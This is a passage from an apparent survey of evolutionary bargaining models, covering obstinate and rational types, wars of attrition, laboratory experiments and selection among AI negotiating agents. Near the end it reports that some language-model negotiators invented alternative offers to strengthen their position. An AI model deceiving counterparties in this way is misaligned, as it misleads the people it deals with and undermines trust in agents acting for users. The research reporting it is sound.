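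The proportions of responsive bargainers on the two sides can also drift apart while the split holds. If 70% of Anna's side is responsive, Ben's side must get more than 0.7 of the pie, or bargainers there who demand all of it would do better. Only splits that leave Anna's side less than 0.3 can then last. If 20% of Ben's side is responsive, Anna's side need only get more than 0.04 for the same reason. The more flexible side can therefore end up with a much smaller share.

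The Nash solution returns if greedy newcomers can ask for only slightly more than the current split gives them. A newcomer on Anna's side who demands x + δ succeeds if the responsive share on Ben's side exceeds u(x)/u(x + δ), and the same condition applies with the sides reversed. With steps of 0.01, the equal split survives responsive shares of up to 99% on Ben's side but only 98% on Anna's. At the Nash solution, both limits are about 98.5%. The outcome then depends, as in Young's model, on how much a small change in the division matters to each side. But Ellingsen's newcomers have no reason to ask for only slightly more, because a responsive opponent who recognises a commitment will yield the whole pie as readily as an extra hundredth of it.

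## When nobody can see who is committed

In Ellingsen's model, responsive bargainers recognise a committed opponent on sight, but a buyer usually can't tell whether a seller who insists her price is final means it. The buyer can find out only by holding out to see whether she gives in. Rational bargainers can then profit by pretending to be obstinate, and much of the pie can be lost while each side waits for the other.

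### Pretending to be obstinate

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players who can keep making offers for as long as they like, though a share is worth less the later it arrives. Each player is obstinate with some probability z. An obstinate player always demands the same share α, accepts any offer of at least α and refuses anything smaller. A rational player can make any demand and abandon it at any time. Neither player knows whether the other is obstinate or rational.

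A rational player who shows that she is flexible has in effect accepted the other side's demand. Suppose Ben knows that Anna is rational, while she still suspects that he may be obstinate. He can keep acting obstinate, and if they can make offers frequently, she gives in almost at once, even when her suspicion is slight. The game theorist Roger Myerson had worked this out for the case where only one side might be obstinate. To avoid showing flexibility, each rational player opens with a demand that an obstinate type might make and waits for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition.

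Suppose Anna demands 0.7 and Ben demands 0.6. Each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and for both of them a share loses 1% of its value per day. Ben can have 0.3 now by accepting Anna's demand. Waiting another day costs him 1% of that, or 0.003. If she gives in that day, he gets 0.6 instead, a gain of 0.3. He is indifferent between waiting and giving in if she gives in with a probability of 1% per day. Anna can have 0.4 now, so the same reasoning requires Ben to give in with a probability of 1.33% per day. With r_B for the rate at which Ben discounts the future, Anna's rate of giving in is

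λ_A = r_B(1 − α_A) / (α_A + α_B − 1).

Obstinate players never give in, so Ben grows more certain that Anna is obstinate the longer she holds out. If she gives in only at this steady rate, he becomes completely certain after

T_A = −ln(z_A) / λ_A,

or 300 days. The same calculation for Ben gives 225 days.

But both players must reach this point at the same time. If only obstinate Bens were left on day 225, a rational Anna would give in that day. A rational Ben would foresee this and stop giving in shortly before, which contradicts the steady rate. Abreu and Gul show that the difference has to disappear at the very start. The player with the larger T is the weaker one, and here that is Anna. She gives in immediately with probability

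1 − z_A · e^(λ_A · T_B),

which is 53%. If she doesn't, the chance that she is obstinate jumps from 5% to 10.6%, and both players now reach certainty on day 225.

The table shows how the result changes when one feature of the example changes. The payoffs are those of rational players.

| | Anna's T (days) | Ben's T (days) | Who gives in at the start | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
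| Original example | 300 | 225 | Anna, 53% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Anna demands only 0.55 | 100 | 112 | Ben, 28% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Anna is obstinate with probability 20% | 161 | 225 | Ben, 57% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Ben's share loses 2% per day | 150 | 225 | Ben, 63% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Both demand 0.7 | 399 | 399 | neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Anna does better by asking for less, because a smaller demand makes Ben less willing to keep waiting. She also does better if he has more reason to think she is obstinate or if he is less patient.

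When both demand 0.7, a rational player earns no more than she would by accepting 0.3 immediately. Together the players lose at least 40% of the pie. Almost all of this loss comes from delay, since only pairs of obstinate players never agree, and these make up 0.25% of encounters. Making obstinate types rarer doesn't help, because rational players still earn 0.3 each.

### Which demand to imitate

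The loss shrinks if rational players have several obstinate types to imitate. A demand becomes less convincing as more rational players copy it, which limits the copying. Suppose 2.5% of players are obstinate and demand 0.7, another 2.5% are obstinate and demand something else, and the other 95% are rational. If half the rational players demand 0.7, a player who makes that demand has a 5% chance of being obstinate. If only a tenth of them do, the chance is 21%. In equilibrium, rational players earn the same from every demand they imitate.

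As obstinate types become very rare, greedier demands fail almost immediately. In the original example, Anna gives in at the start with probability 53% when each player has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and with probability 97% when that chance is one in a million. Abreu and Gul prove that if the obstinate types make a rich enough variety of demands, delay disappears in this limit and the players divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates. Equally patient players get half each, and if Ben discounts the future twice as fast as Anna, she gets two thirds. Anna's share x maximises x^(r_B) · (1 − x)^(r_A), where r_A and r_B are Anna's and Ben's discount rates, so this division is another weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution.

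The result hardly depends on the bargaining procedure. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic model of alternating offers, which has no obstinate types, Anna gets a third of the pie if she takes ten minutes to make each counter-offer and Ben takes five, even though they are equally patient. In Abreu and Gul's model, such details don't matter once the players have stated their opening demands, as long as both can make offers frequently. Who states a demand first can still matter, and so can the details of the procedure if some types demand 0.7 but would secretly accept a little less.

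### A small cost of being rational

Abreu and Gul take the obstinate types as given. An evolutionary model has to explain why such types survive, since a rational player can copy them and still give in once it becomes clear that the other side never will. But the option to give in is worth very little. When both players demand 0.7 and 5% of players are obstinate, a rational player earns 0.3000 and an obstinate one 0.2997. Their payoffs differ only when the opponent is also obstinate, and then only after more than a year of waiting.

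Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, let evolution determine the types and assume a deduction from rational players' payoffs for their more sophisticated behaviour. They prove that however small this deduction is, an evolutionarily stable population must contain obstinate types. If everybody were rational, nobody would need the ability to give in to an obstinate opponent, and a player who stuck to the usual demand would avoid the deduction.

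Their stability condition also jointly restricts which obstinate types can coexist, how common each type is and how many players are rational. An earlier working paper, Abreu and Sethi (2001), *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, reports that stable populations still range from ones that agree immediately to ones that waste almost everything. Obstinate types are most common at these two extremes.

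The following simplified calculation, which adds a cost of rationality to Abreu and Gul's formulas, suggests why. It is not Abreu and Sethi's own analysis.

Suppose being rational reduces a player's payoff by 0.001, and every player, rational or obstinate, demands 0.7. If a share z of the population is obstinate, an obstinate player earns 0.3 · z^(7/3) less than a rational one, ignoring that reduction. Obstinate players become more common until this disadvantage equals 0.001, at 8.7% of the population. Both types then earn 0.299.

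A modest obstinate newcomer who demands 0.3 can enter this population. Everyone accepts that demand at once, so the newcomer earns 0.300, with nothing deducted for rationality. As modest types spread, however, greedy players, who demand 0.7, benefit more than modest ones do. A greedy player gets 0.7 from a modest one, while two modest players who meet get half each on average, because one accepts the other's demand. The shares settle when modest types make up 0.5% of the population and everyone earns 0.301.

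This small minority of modest types also stops greedy demands from escalating. Someone who always demands 0.8 gets nothing from modest types, who insist on their 0.3. This lowers her average payoff by 0.0035 compared with the 0.7 demanders, while demanding more can raise it by at most 0.001. An obstinate newcomer who demands half also fails, earning about 0.297, because smaller demands shorten the wait, so the loss from meeting another obstinate player comes sooner and matters more.

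The same calculation works for other pairs of demands that add up to the whole pie. Rational players always imitate the greedy type.

| Obstinate demands | Modest obstinate | Greedy obstinate | Rational | Share of the pie wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.498 and 0.502 | 50% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 10% | 0.3% | 89.7% | 2% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 97.2% | 20% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 90.8% | 40% |
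| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3% | 59.8% | 39.9% | 80% |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.2% | 81.2% | 18.6% | 90% |

Obstinate types are most common at both ends of the table, as in Abreu and Sethi's result. When demands are nearly equal, a modest type gives up so little that many can survive. When demands are extreme, players wait so long before giving in that being able to give in is worth almost nothing. When the demand is exactly half, obstinate fair types can make up the whole population, because a rational newcomer would get the same half minus the 0.001 deducted for being rational.

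A smaller payoff penalty for rationality makes obstinate types rarer but doesn't reduce the waste much. If the penalty were only a millionth of the pie, less than 0.5% of the population would be obstinate when the demands are 0.3 and 0.7. The population would still lose 40% of the pie, because everyone else would be imitating the greedy type.

All this assumes that rational players quickly imitate any successful new demand. If they were slow to do so, rational opponents would recognise an obstinate newcomer by her demand for half and give in at once. She would earn about 0.46 while the residents earned 0.30. In *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2006), Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh make the same assumption in a model of revenge, where behaviour adapts quickly to the current mix of types and the mix itself changes slowly. They note that Abreu and Sethi had independently arrived at essentially the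 same concept of long-run equilibrium.

Rational players could be at a disadvantage because a complicated strategy takes time and effort to learn and carry out. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines this disadvantage in a general class of two-player games, where rational players may also care about each other's payoffs. Some of these preferences are stable as long as everyone is rational, but they are no longer the only stable outcome once players who commit to one action can compete.

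### Refusing a low offer

A responder who refuses low offers in an ultimatum game is also making a commitment, and the proposer may not know about it. Tough bargainers survive in Poulsen's two-stage demand game, but they die out in the ultimatum game if proposers can't directly observe the responder's commitment.

Suppose tough responders refuse anything below half, others accept any offer, and proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1. If 20% of responders are tough, a proposer who can't tell them apart earns 0.5 from the fair offer and an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the low one, so she makes the low offer to everyone. Tough responders get nothing and the others get 0.1, so toughness becomes rarer. If the proposer could see who was tough, she would offer those responders half, and they would earn five times as much as the rest.

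If more than four ninths of responders were tough, proposers would offer half to everyone even without seeing their types. But tough responders would then earn no more than the others, and any stray low offer would hurt them. Fair types have the same weakness in Ellingsen's model.

The two-stage demand game produces waste only when greedy bargainers meet each other. According to Poulsen's *On Efficiency, Tie Breaking Rules and Role Assignment Procedures in Evolutionary Bargaining*, this waste arises under any way of assigning roles that sometimes puts two players in the same role. In an ultimatum game, a proposer always meets a responder, so two greedy proposers never meet.

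Konrad and Morath (2016) seem to contradict Poulsen. In their take-it-or-leave-it bargaining game, evolution favours responders who refuse offers that would leave them better off than no deal. Proposers may respond by offering more, but trade is still less likely than among players who maximised their own payoffs. Trade can break down even when the responder has no private information.

The difference comes from the size of the population. Evolution favours those who do better than others, and in a small group, people can also get ahead by making their rivals worse off. Suppose someone in a group of N people receives an offer of s from a pie of 1. If she refuses, she loses s and the proposer loses 1 − s, which lowers the average payoff of the other N − 1 people by (1 − s)/(N − 1). Refusing improves her position relative to that average if this exceeds s, which simplifies to

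s < 1/N.

A person in a group of two gains by refusing any offer below half. In a group of ten the threshold falls to a tenth, and in a group of a million it falls to a millionth. Friedman and Singh make the same distinction between small and large groups for revenge. It can survive in small groups because a vengeful person may hurt others more than herself, but this advantage disappears in a large population.

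So a hidden commitment to refuse can survive without influencing the proposer's offer, as long as the group is small. Konrad and Morath point out that an observer might easily mistake the motive for such refusals for a desire to punish selfish proposers. In a related paper on violent conflict, Konrad and Morath (2015) apply the same reasoning to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. They find that evolution widens the range of peaceful divisions that players reject in favour of fighting.

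### When stubborn players choose their demand

An obstinate type's demand is a fixed trait, whereas politicians who bind themselves usually choose a demand before committing to it. Before the Brexit negotiations, the British prime minister Theresa May publicly announced red lines, such as leaving the EU's single market, that she could not abandon without a severe political penalty at home. She had a better idea than the governments she was negotiating with of how severe that penalty would be.

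*Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) changes Abreu and Gul's model to allow for this. Its stubborn players know from the start that they won't be able to retreat, and they choose their opening demand accordingly. The two sides state their demands simultaneously, and if these are incompatible, a war of attrition follows, as in the original model.

When nobody can see who is committed, the clear prediction disappears. In one example, 10% of players are stubborn and everyone demands either 1/3 or 4/5. Rational players demand 4/5 62% of the time, and stubborn players 77% of the time. Two players who both demand 1/3 agree at once. If the demands differ, the player who asked for 4/5 gives in immediately about 72% of the time. Rational players earn 0.371 on average and stubborn players 0.362, so the two sides together waste about a quarter of the pie.

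Both kinds of player could earn half if everyone demanded half. But in this equilibrium, players assume that anyone who makes an unexpected demand is rational and refuse to give in, so even a stubborn player does better by making one of the two usual demands. Such beliefs can't change the behaviour of Abreu and Gul's obstinate types, whose demands are fixed.

As stubborn players become very rare, the average payoff can approach any value between zero and half the pie, depending on the pair of demands. It approaches 0.41 with demands of 1/3 and 4/5, and 0.015 with demands of 0.01 and 0.995. Rarer obstinacy only widens the range of possible outcomes here, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it makes bargaining more efficient if there are enough types to imitate. When almost everyone is stubborn, the only symmetric outcomes are that nearly all players demand half and agree at once, or that stubborn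 players demand the whole pie and almost everything is lost. Intermediate demands fail because a stubborn player would rather ask for very little than risk an endless standoff with another.

These results depend heavily on the beliefs that Sanktjohanser allows. If players had to allow some chance that an unexpected demand came from a stubborn player, the only symmetric outcome in which both kinds of player make the same demands would be for everyone to ask for half. As committed players become rare, adding a few obstinate types who always demand half has the same effect. When committed players are more common, many outcomes can remain possible even with such types. That case may matter more in practice. Sanktjohanser cites a study of eBay bargaining in which a significant portion of negotiations ended without agreement after a delay, which is hard to explain if stubborn people are rare.

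The prediction also depends on when people find out that they are committed. In a model by the economist Shinsuke Kambe, they learn this only after choosing a demand, so the demand reveals nothing about them and the clear prediction returns. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives a situation that fits each assumption. Abreu and Gul's fits an employee whose manager sends her to deliver a demand she has no authority to change. Kambe's fits a company that makes an offer and then can no longer change it because a fundraising round goes badly.

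Sanktjohanser doesn't let the share of stubborn players evolve. But in her example, rational players earn only 0.009 more than stubborn ones, so subtracting 0.01 from the rational players' payoff for being able to retreat would put stubborn players ahead.

### What being seen does for a commitment

In Abreu and Gul's model, an obstinate player would gain a great deal from being recognised. Suppose 5% of players are obstinate and demand 0.7, and everyone can see who they are. Rational players would give in to them immediately and split the pie equally with each other, so obstinate players would earn about 0.67 and rational players 0.49. When types are hidden, both earn about 0.30, and obstinate types survive only if there is a cost of rationality. Rational players also earn less when types are hidden, because they spend most of their time waiting for other rational players to give in.

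Sanktjohanser's stubborn players gain less from being recognized. In another of her examples, half the players are stubborn and demand 1/3, while the rational ones demand 4/5, so a player's demand shows whether she is stubborn. A rational player gives in to a stubborn one at once, but the stubborn one gets only the third she asked for. If she asked for more, other players would take her for rational and refuse. Stubborn players earn 0.417 on average and rational ones 0.433. Delay occurs only between rational players, so a long standoff is a sign that neither player is stubborn.

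Toughness can also be a matter of degree. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that under a broad class of bargaining procedures, a population ends up moderately tough. They explain that toughness benefits a bargainer because the opponent sees it and adjusts to it.

A seller's goods cost her nothing, but she bargains as if they had cost her t. The buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If it exceeds t, they trade at a price halfway between t and the valuation. With t = 0, she earns 0.25 on average. With t = 1/3, she loses a third of her sales but earns 0.33, because the remaining buyers pay more. With t = 0.8, she sells so rarely that she earns only 0.17. If buyers couldn't see how tough she was, they would base the price on how tough sellers usually are. Being tougher than usual would then lose her sales without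 raising the price.

*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) describes a similar trade-off for states, where being irrationally tough brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict.

Real bargainers can usually see only partly how committed the other side is. In Friedman and Singh's model, one player decides whether to trust another. Without trust, both get 0. If she trusts him and he cooperates, both get 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1, but she can then give up some of her payoff to reduce his. Suppose she is vengeful enough to give up 0.75 to reduce his payoff by 1.5. Betrayal would leave him with 0.5, so if he can see how vengeful she is, he cooperates and she never has to take revenge. If he can't see it, her vengefulness doesn't affect his choice, and whenever he betrays her she ends up with −1.75 instead of −1.

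Friedman and Singh then let him sometimes misjudge her and let both players make occasional mistakes. In the long run, either vengeful people die out and nobody gains from trust, or vengeful and forgiving people coexist and both benefit. A commitment can therefore survive imperfect recognition, but the opponent has to perceive something of the person's character directly. Friedman and Singh note that he could not infer enough from her decision to trust him.

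## Laboratory evidence on stubborn demands

Experimenters can study commitment by programming a computer to be an obstinate bargainer and pairing it with real people. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) used this method in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types* to test Abreu and Gul's prediction that rational people will imitate such a bargainer.

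### Copying a stubborn computer

In one experiment, two players state demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the amount available, each player repeatedly chooses between insisting on her opening demand and giving in. Players are paid by lottery, which in theory makes their attitudes to risk irrelevant, although it is unclear whether this works in practice.

Some participants copied the computer players' demands, as the theory predicts. Others opened by asking only for what the obstinate demand would leave them, in effect giving in before any conflict began. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful where the reasons for some bargainers' obstinacy are well established.

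Some participants may themselves have been obstinate, which would help explain both departures from the theory. In earlier experiments with a shrinking pie, some people refused an offer and then asked for less money than it would have given them. For example, someone might refuse 45% of the pie and then ask for 48% after it had shrunk by a tenth, which is about 43% of the original pie. An obstinate type who insists on a fixed percentage would do this, but a person who wants as much money as possible would have little reason to.

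Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tried to measure how common such people are. Their participants, students in Oslo and Copenhagen, took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after each round. In some treatments, two computer players that always demanded 70% joined each group of eight people. Participants knew this, but not whether a given opponent was a computer. In some treatments, players could also walk away, leaving each side with a third of the pie.

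Without the computer players, two self-interested bargainers should agree at once, with the proposer getting about 53%. The table shows what people demanded in the first round, excluding the first three games.

| Treatment | Participants | Demanded more than two thirds | Demanded between half and two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer players, no walking away | 96 | about 45% | 21% |
| Computer players, walking away allowed | 96 | 13% | 42% |
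| People only, no walking away | 40 | 11% | 54% |
| People only, walking away allowed | 40 | 10% | 56% |

A rough calculation shows why copying the computer players was tempting in the first treatment. A quarter of a participant's opponents were computer players, so an opening demand for 70% came from a computer about 43% of the time. The responder could take 30% immediately, or refuse and demand 70% of the smaller pie. If she planned to give in in the next round, refusing was worthwhile if the opponent had more than a 15% chance of accepting her demand. A person copying the computer therefore had to hold out quite often to be convincing.

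The option to walk away removes the temptation to copy the computer's demand for 70% of the pie. Walking away gives a responder a third, more than the 30% the computer leaves, so a responder who suspects a computer player will walk away. Someone who copied the computer's demand then gets a third instead of 70%. As predicted, such demands fell sharply when people could walk away. When there were no computer players to copy, the option made almost no difference to aggressive demands. People seem to imitate obstinacy mainly when they all know that obstinate players exist and what they demand.

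Heggedal and colleagues take the remaining 10 to 13% as their estimate of the share of people who are obstinate themselves. These people kept up their demands in later games, although opponents routinely rejected them. But in the treatment where people played only against other people and could not walk away, just half of those who opened by demanding more than two thirds did so again when the game reached their next turn to propose. The share of people who never change their demands is therefore probably lower than the estimate.

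Being able to walk away shortened delays but didn't make bargaining more efficient overall. Some people walked away from unequal offers worth more than the third of the pie they would get by leaving, and another third was then lost. Heggedal and colleagues attribute these refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. These people refused greedy demands, as the fair types in Ellingsen's model do, but a fair type obstinately insists on half and wouldn't settle for a third either.

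### Commitments that everyone can see

The people in these experiments had to guess whether an opponent would back down. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, commitments were visible and impossible to break. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and assigned 96 to each of three treatments. Each student stayed in the role of proposer or responder for 16 rounds and met a different opponent every time. Each pair had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. If they disagreed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

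In the first treatment, an ordinary ultimatum game, the responder privately set the smallest offer she would accept. In the second, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, so it became a commitment. In the third, both players committed simultaneously before the proposer made an offer. Because the first two treatments differ mainly in whether the proposer can see the responder's minimum, they are a good test of the claim that toughness is profitable only when the other side can see it.

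By the final rounds, responders whose minimum was visible to proposers demanded about 2.7 euros more than responders whose minimum was hidden. But most asked for only 5 or 6 euros, far less than the 10 that a self-interested responder should demand. Nobody committed to 10, whereas seven proposers in the ultimatum game tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in all.

Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment across the two treatments at 6.448 euros. The true average is probably about half a euro lower, close to 6 euros or half the pie, because their statistical method treats a commitment of 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 6.99. For the late rounds when both players could commit, the method gives an average of nearly 6.4, even though almost everyone in those rounds chose 5 or 6.

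The next table compares the predicted payoffs with final-round payoffs calculated from Chlaß and Miettinen's regression estimates. The prediction for the third treatment assumes that proposers avoid commitments that could only hurt them.

| Who can commit | Predicted: proposer | Predicted: responder | Estimated: proposer | Estimated: responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
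| Responder | 2 | 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Commitment raised responders' payoffs by more than 2 euros, but proposers earned about the same in all three treatments. Most of the responders' gain therefore came from avoiding disagreements, which were common when proposers had to guess the lowest acceptable offer. By the final rounds, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when responders could commit than in the ultimatum game, and about 26 points more likely when both sides could commit.

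Collisions between simultaneous commitments, which Schelling had warned about, almost disappeared with practice. When both sides could commit, nearly everyone in both roles eventually committed to 5 or 6 euros. Proposers had no reason to commit, but by the last round their commitments were indistinguishable from the responders'. The students behaved much like a population of Ellingsen's fair types, although they probably had the idea of an equal split before the experiment began.

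Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders exploited their position less than proposers did in the ultimatum game. Responders did demand smaller amounts, but they were at least as demanding when measured by their share of the gains from agreement. Agreeing on how to split the 12-euro pie creates only 10 euros of gains, because the proposer gets 2 euros even without an agreement. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered 40% of the pie on average and so kept about 7.20 euros, or 52% of the gains. A responder who commits to 6 euros claims 60%. Both groups claimed much less than the theory predicts.

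Chlaß and Miettinen also conclude that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their comparison over all 16 rounds showed no significant difference (p = 0.507).

Responders had good reason for restraint if proposers were willing to punish greed. If a proposer always accepts a commitment to 6 euros, committing to 7 is profitable only if more than six in seven proposers accept it. Chlaß and Miettinen show that a simple model of reciprocity can produce roughly this behaviour. In the model, someone who can no longer get an equal split because of the other player's choice values her own money minus θ times the other player's. With θ = 2/3, a proposer facing a commitment to 7 euros compares

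5 − (2/3 × 7) = 0.33

from agreeing with 2 from refusing, so she refuses. She accepts a commitment to 6, which still allows an equal split. In the ultimatum game, a responder with the same θ accepts 4 euros, because refusing would still leave the proposer with 2. The model therefore predicts offers of 4 and commitments of 6, close to what people chose. But it also predicts that proposers refuse every commitment above 6. In practice, about a fifth of responders' commitments remained above 6 when only they could commit, and proposers partly learned to give way.

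According to Chlaß and Miettinen, a concern that both sides should have similar freedom of choice could also explain the results. They argue that a dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain the results on its own, because in the ultimatum game responders stayed much closer to the equal split than proposers did.

People often take less advantage of a strong bargaining position than theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) also found this in an experiment where one side could sometimes get more than half the pie without an agreement. In those cases, accepting an equal split would leave that side worse off than not agreeing.

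The proposers who saw a commitment had all the information that Ellingsen's responsive types need, but they didn't always give in. If responsive people will lose money to punish greed, greedy types gain less from meeting them, and a population may need fewer fair types to keep greedy types out.

### Learning from other people's bargains

Experiments like these can show whether people make obstinate demands and what those demands earn against the other participants, but not which type would spread over many generations, because a student who bargains badly still takes part in the next round. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, a person who demanded more than two thirds of the pie usually ended up with a third when the opponent could walk away. Selection would make such people rarer if moderate demands earned more, but they stayed in the experiment.

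A tough personality does not necessarily make a person good at bargaining. Keser, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Bargaining and the Role of Negotiators' Competitiveness*, studied an ultimatum game in which the responder can first request a share. Highly competitive people earned less in both roles. As proposers they made low offers that responders often rejected, and as responders they asked for too much. If people copied those who earned more, this kind of toughness would become less common in a similar population. But a competitive person can still back down, so the result is only weak evidence about commitments that the other side can see and believe.

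Laboratory subjects can copy each other if the experimenter shows them how others are doing. *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, by Duffy and Feltovich, reports an experiment in which 72 students at the University of Pittsburgh played an ultimatum game over 10 dollars for 40 rounds, keeping the same role but changing partners at random. In half of the six sessions, everyone also saw what one other randomly chosen pair had done and earned in the round just finished.

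When proposers could watch others, their average demand fell from 5.85 dollars in the first five rounds to 5.27 in the last five. In sessions without this information, it rose from 6.09 to 6.36. In the last 30 rounds of those sessions, responders accepted more than 80% of demands for 7 dollars, so demanding 7 earned at least 5.60 on average, compared with at most 5 for demanding half.

Proposers paid attention to the results they observed. The table shows how often they demanded at least 6 dollars in the next round, by their own result and the result they observed.

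| Own result | Saw a demand for 6 dollars accepted | Saw a demand for 6 dollars rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for 5 accepted | 58% | 51% |
| Demand for 6 accepted | 82% | 42% |
| Demand for 6 rejected | 44% | 32% |

A proposer who had just succeeded with a demand for 6 dollars was about half as likely to ask for that much again after seeing someone else fail with it. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, Duffy and Feltovich randomly paired each proposer in the other sessions with someone whose result she had not seen. Among those who had succeeded with 6 dollars, the share who asked for it again differed little with the unseen result (77% and 81%).

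In simulations run before the experiment, players became more likely to repeat whatever had earned money, counting other people's earnings half as much as their own. The simulated proposers also demanded less when they could observe others. This fits Dawid and Dermietzel's finding that observing more agents usually kept populations closer to the equal split.

Copying may not explain the whole fall in demands. When others could watch, responders also became less willing over time to accept greedy demands, compared with responders in the other sessions. A responder who rejected a low offer while being watched showed two proposers, instead of one, that greed might fail. But the difference in responders' behaviour appears only in the analysis of individual decisions, and comparisons between whole sessions found no significant difference in acceptance rates. Even for proposers' demands, the comparison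 of sessions over all 40 rounds is significant only at the 10% level, because there were just three sessions of each kind.

People in this experiment copied a demand or a response that had worked in the previous round. They couldn't see whether the other person was committed or flexible, or how well that way of bargaining did on average. The experiment therefore tests whether people move towards what succeeds for others, which is one part of the evolutionary explanation, but it doesn't test the competition between obstinate and responsive types.

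Learning from experience doesn't always lead people to equal division, even when they are in identical positions. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues observed groups of people with equal endowments settle on conventions of unequal division in symmetric bargaining games, which they found roughly consistent with a mathematical model of adaptive learning. A preference for symmetry may help a group find the equal split, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will settle on it.

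## Selection for commitment among AI agents

Some companies already let software bargain for them. In 2022 Walmart began renegotiating supplier contracts through an automated platform built by Pactum, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Newer negotiating agents are language models, programs trained on text that can hold a conversation and follow written instructions. If such agents meet often enough, those that earn more may become more common, as in the models of human bargaining.

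### What selects among AI agents

Selection can happen during an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the agent after each attempt to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *EvoEmo* (2025) resembles biological evolution more closely. It searches for the emotions a language-model agent should express during a price negotiation by recombining and mutating strategies and passing on those that earn the most against particular opponents. Training for reward may make an agent tougher without anyone intending it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite an experiment in which an agent trained for reward failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent that imitated human negotiators.

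Developers also select among agents when they try several versions and keep the best negotiator. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, tested them against each other and revised them before the final round. The person whose agent claimed the most value worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation for large corporations.

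Users can then copy whichever agents do well for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who choose a model and a general attitude for their assistants, with less successful users imitating more successful ones. With moderate selection and some mutation, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix of assistants and never settles on a single kind. The assistants play social dilemmas, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each member gains by holding back, so the simulation doesn't show which demands would spread in bargaining.

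All three processes reward an agent for what it earns, and in Ellingsen's model the earnings from commitment depend on the opponents. An agent trained mostly against opponents who give way should therefore learn to demand a lot, while one trained against opponents who insist on half should not.

### Whether AI agents can recognise a commitment

Applying the evolutionary models to AI agents requires inference, and the first question is whether one agent can tell that another is committed. Programs could be much easier to read than people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies'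 names were hidden and 84% when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. Accuracy was lower for strategies that act partly at random. A bargaining program that always demands 0.7 would be far simpler than most of these strategies, so a capable language model should recognise it easily.

A language model's way of bargaining is encoded in its parameters, which nobody can read like a short program. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Conversation is a poor substitute for reading an agent's code, because an agent that says it can't go lower may be bluffing. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position.

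Partial recognition would weaken greedy types. Suppose responsive agents recognise a committed opponent with probability q and otherwise claim half. In a population with a share x of fair types, a newcomer who demands the whole pie then earns q(1 − x), and the population can keep it out if

x > 1 − 1/(2q).

If responsive agents recognize every commitment, the share of fair types needed to protect them is one half, which is Ellingsen's threshold. Missing some commitments makes responsive agents harder to exploit, so the required share falls. It is 37.5% when they recognize 80% of commitments (q = 0.8) and zero when they recognize half or fewer.

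An agent must also be able to use what it recognises. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested language-model agents that bargained over several issues and sometimes received information about the other side's preferences. The agents modelled these preferences accurately and early, but this did not reliably bring them better deals. The better-informed side often got less in return for its concessions, and final agreements depended heavily on opening offers. These agents had much of the responsive type's information but lacked its ability to find the best reply, and anyone who opened with a high demand could probably exploit them.

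### Uncertain stakes and the cost of thinking

AI agents will often bargain without knowing exactly how much there is to divide. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) includes this uncertainty in a supply-chain experiment with nine models and 2,160 negotiations, in which the buyer has private information about whether demand is high or low. In Ellingsen's model, enough uncertainty of this kind favours flexible bargainers, whose presence in turn favours greedy ones.

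That result may not carry over, because a software agent can see the size of the pie without also giving way to committed opponents. It could look up current prices and still refuse to accept less than half of the pie. In the earlier example, where the pie was either 1 or 0.6, a population of such agents would earn 0.40 each and never disagree. A newcomer with a fixed demand of 0.5 would reach agreement only when the pie was large and would earn 0.25, so the equal split would survive uncertainty.

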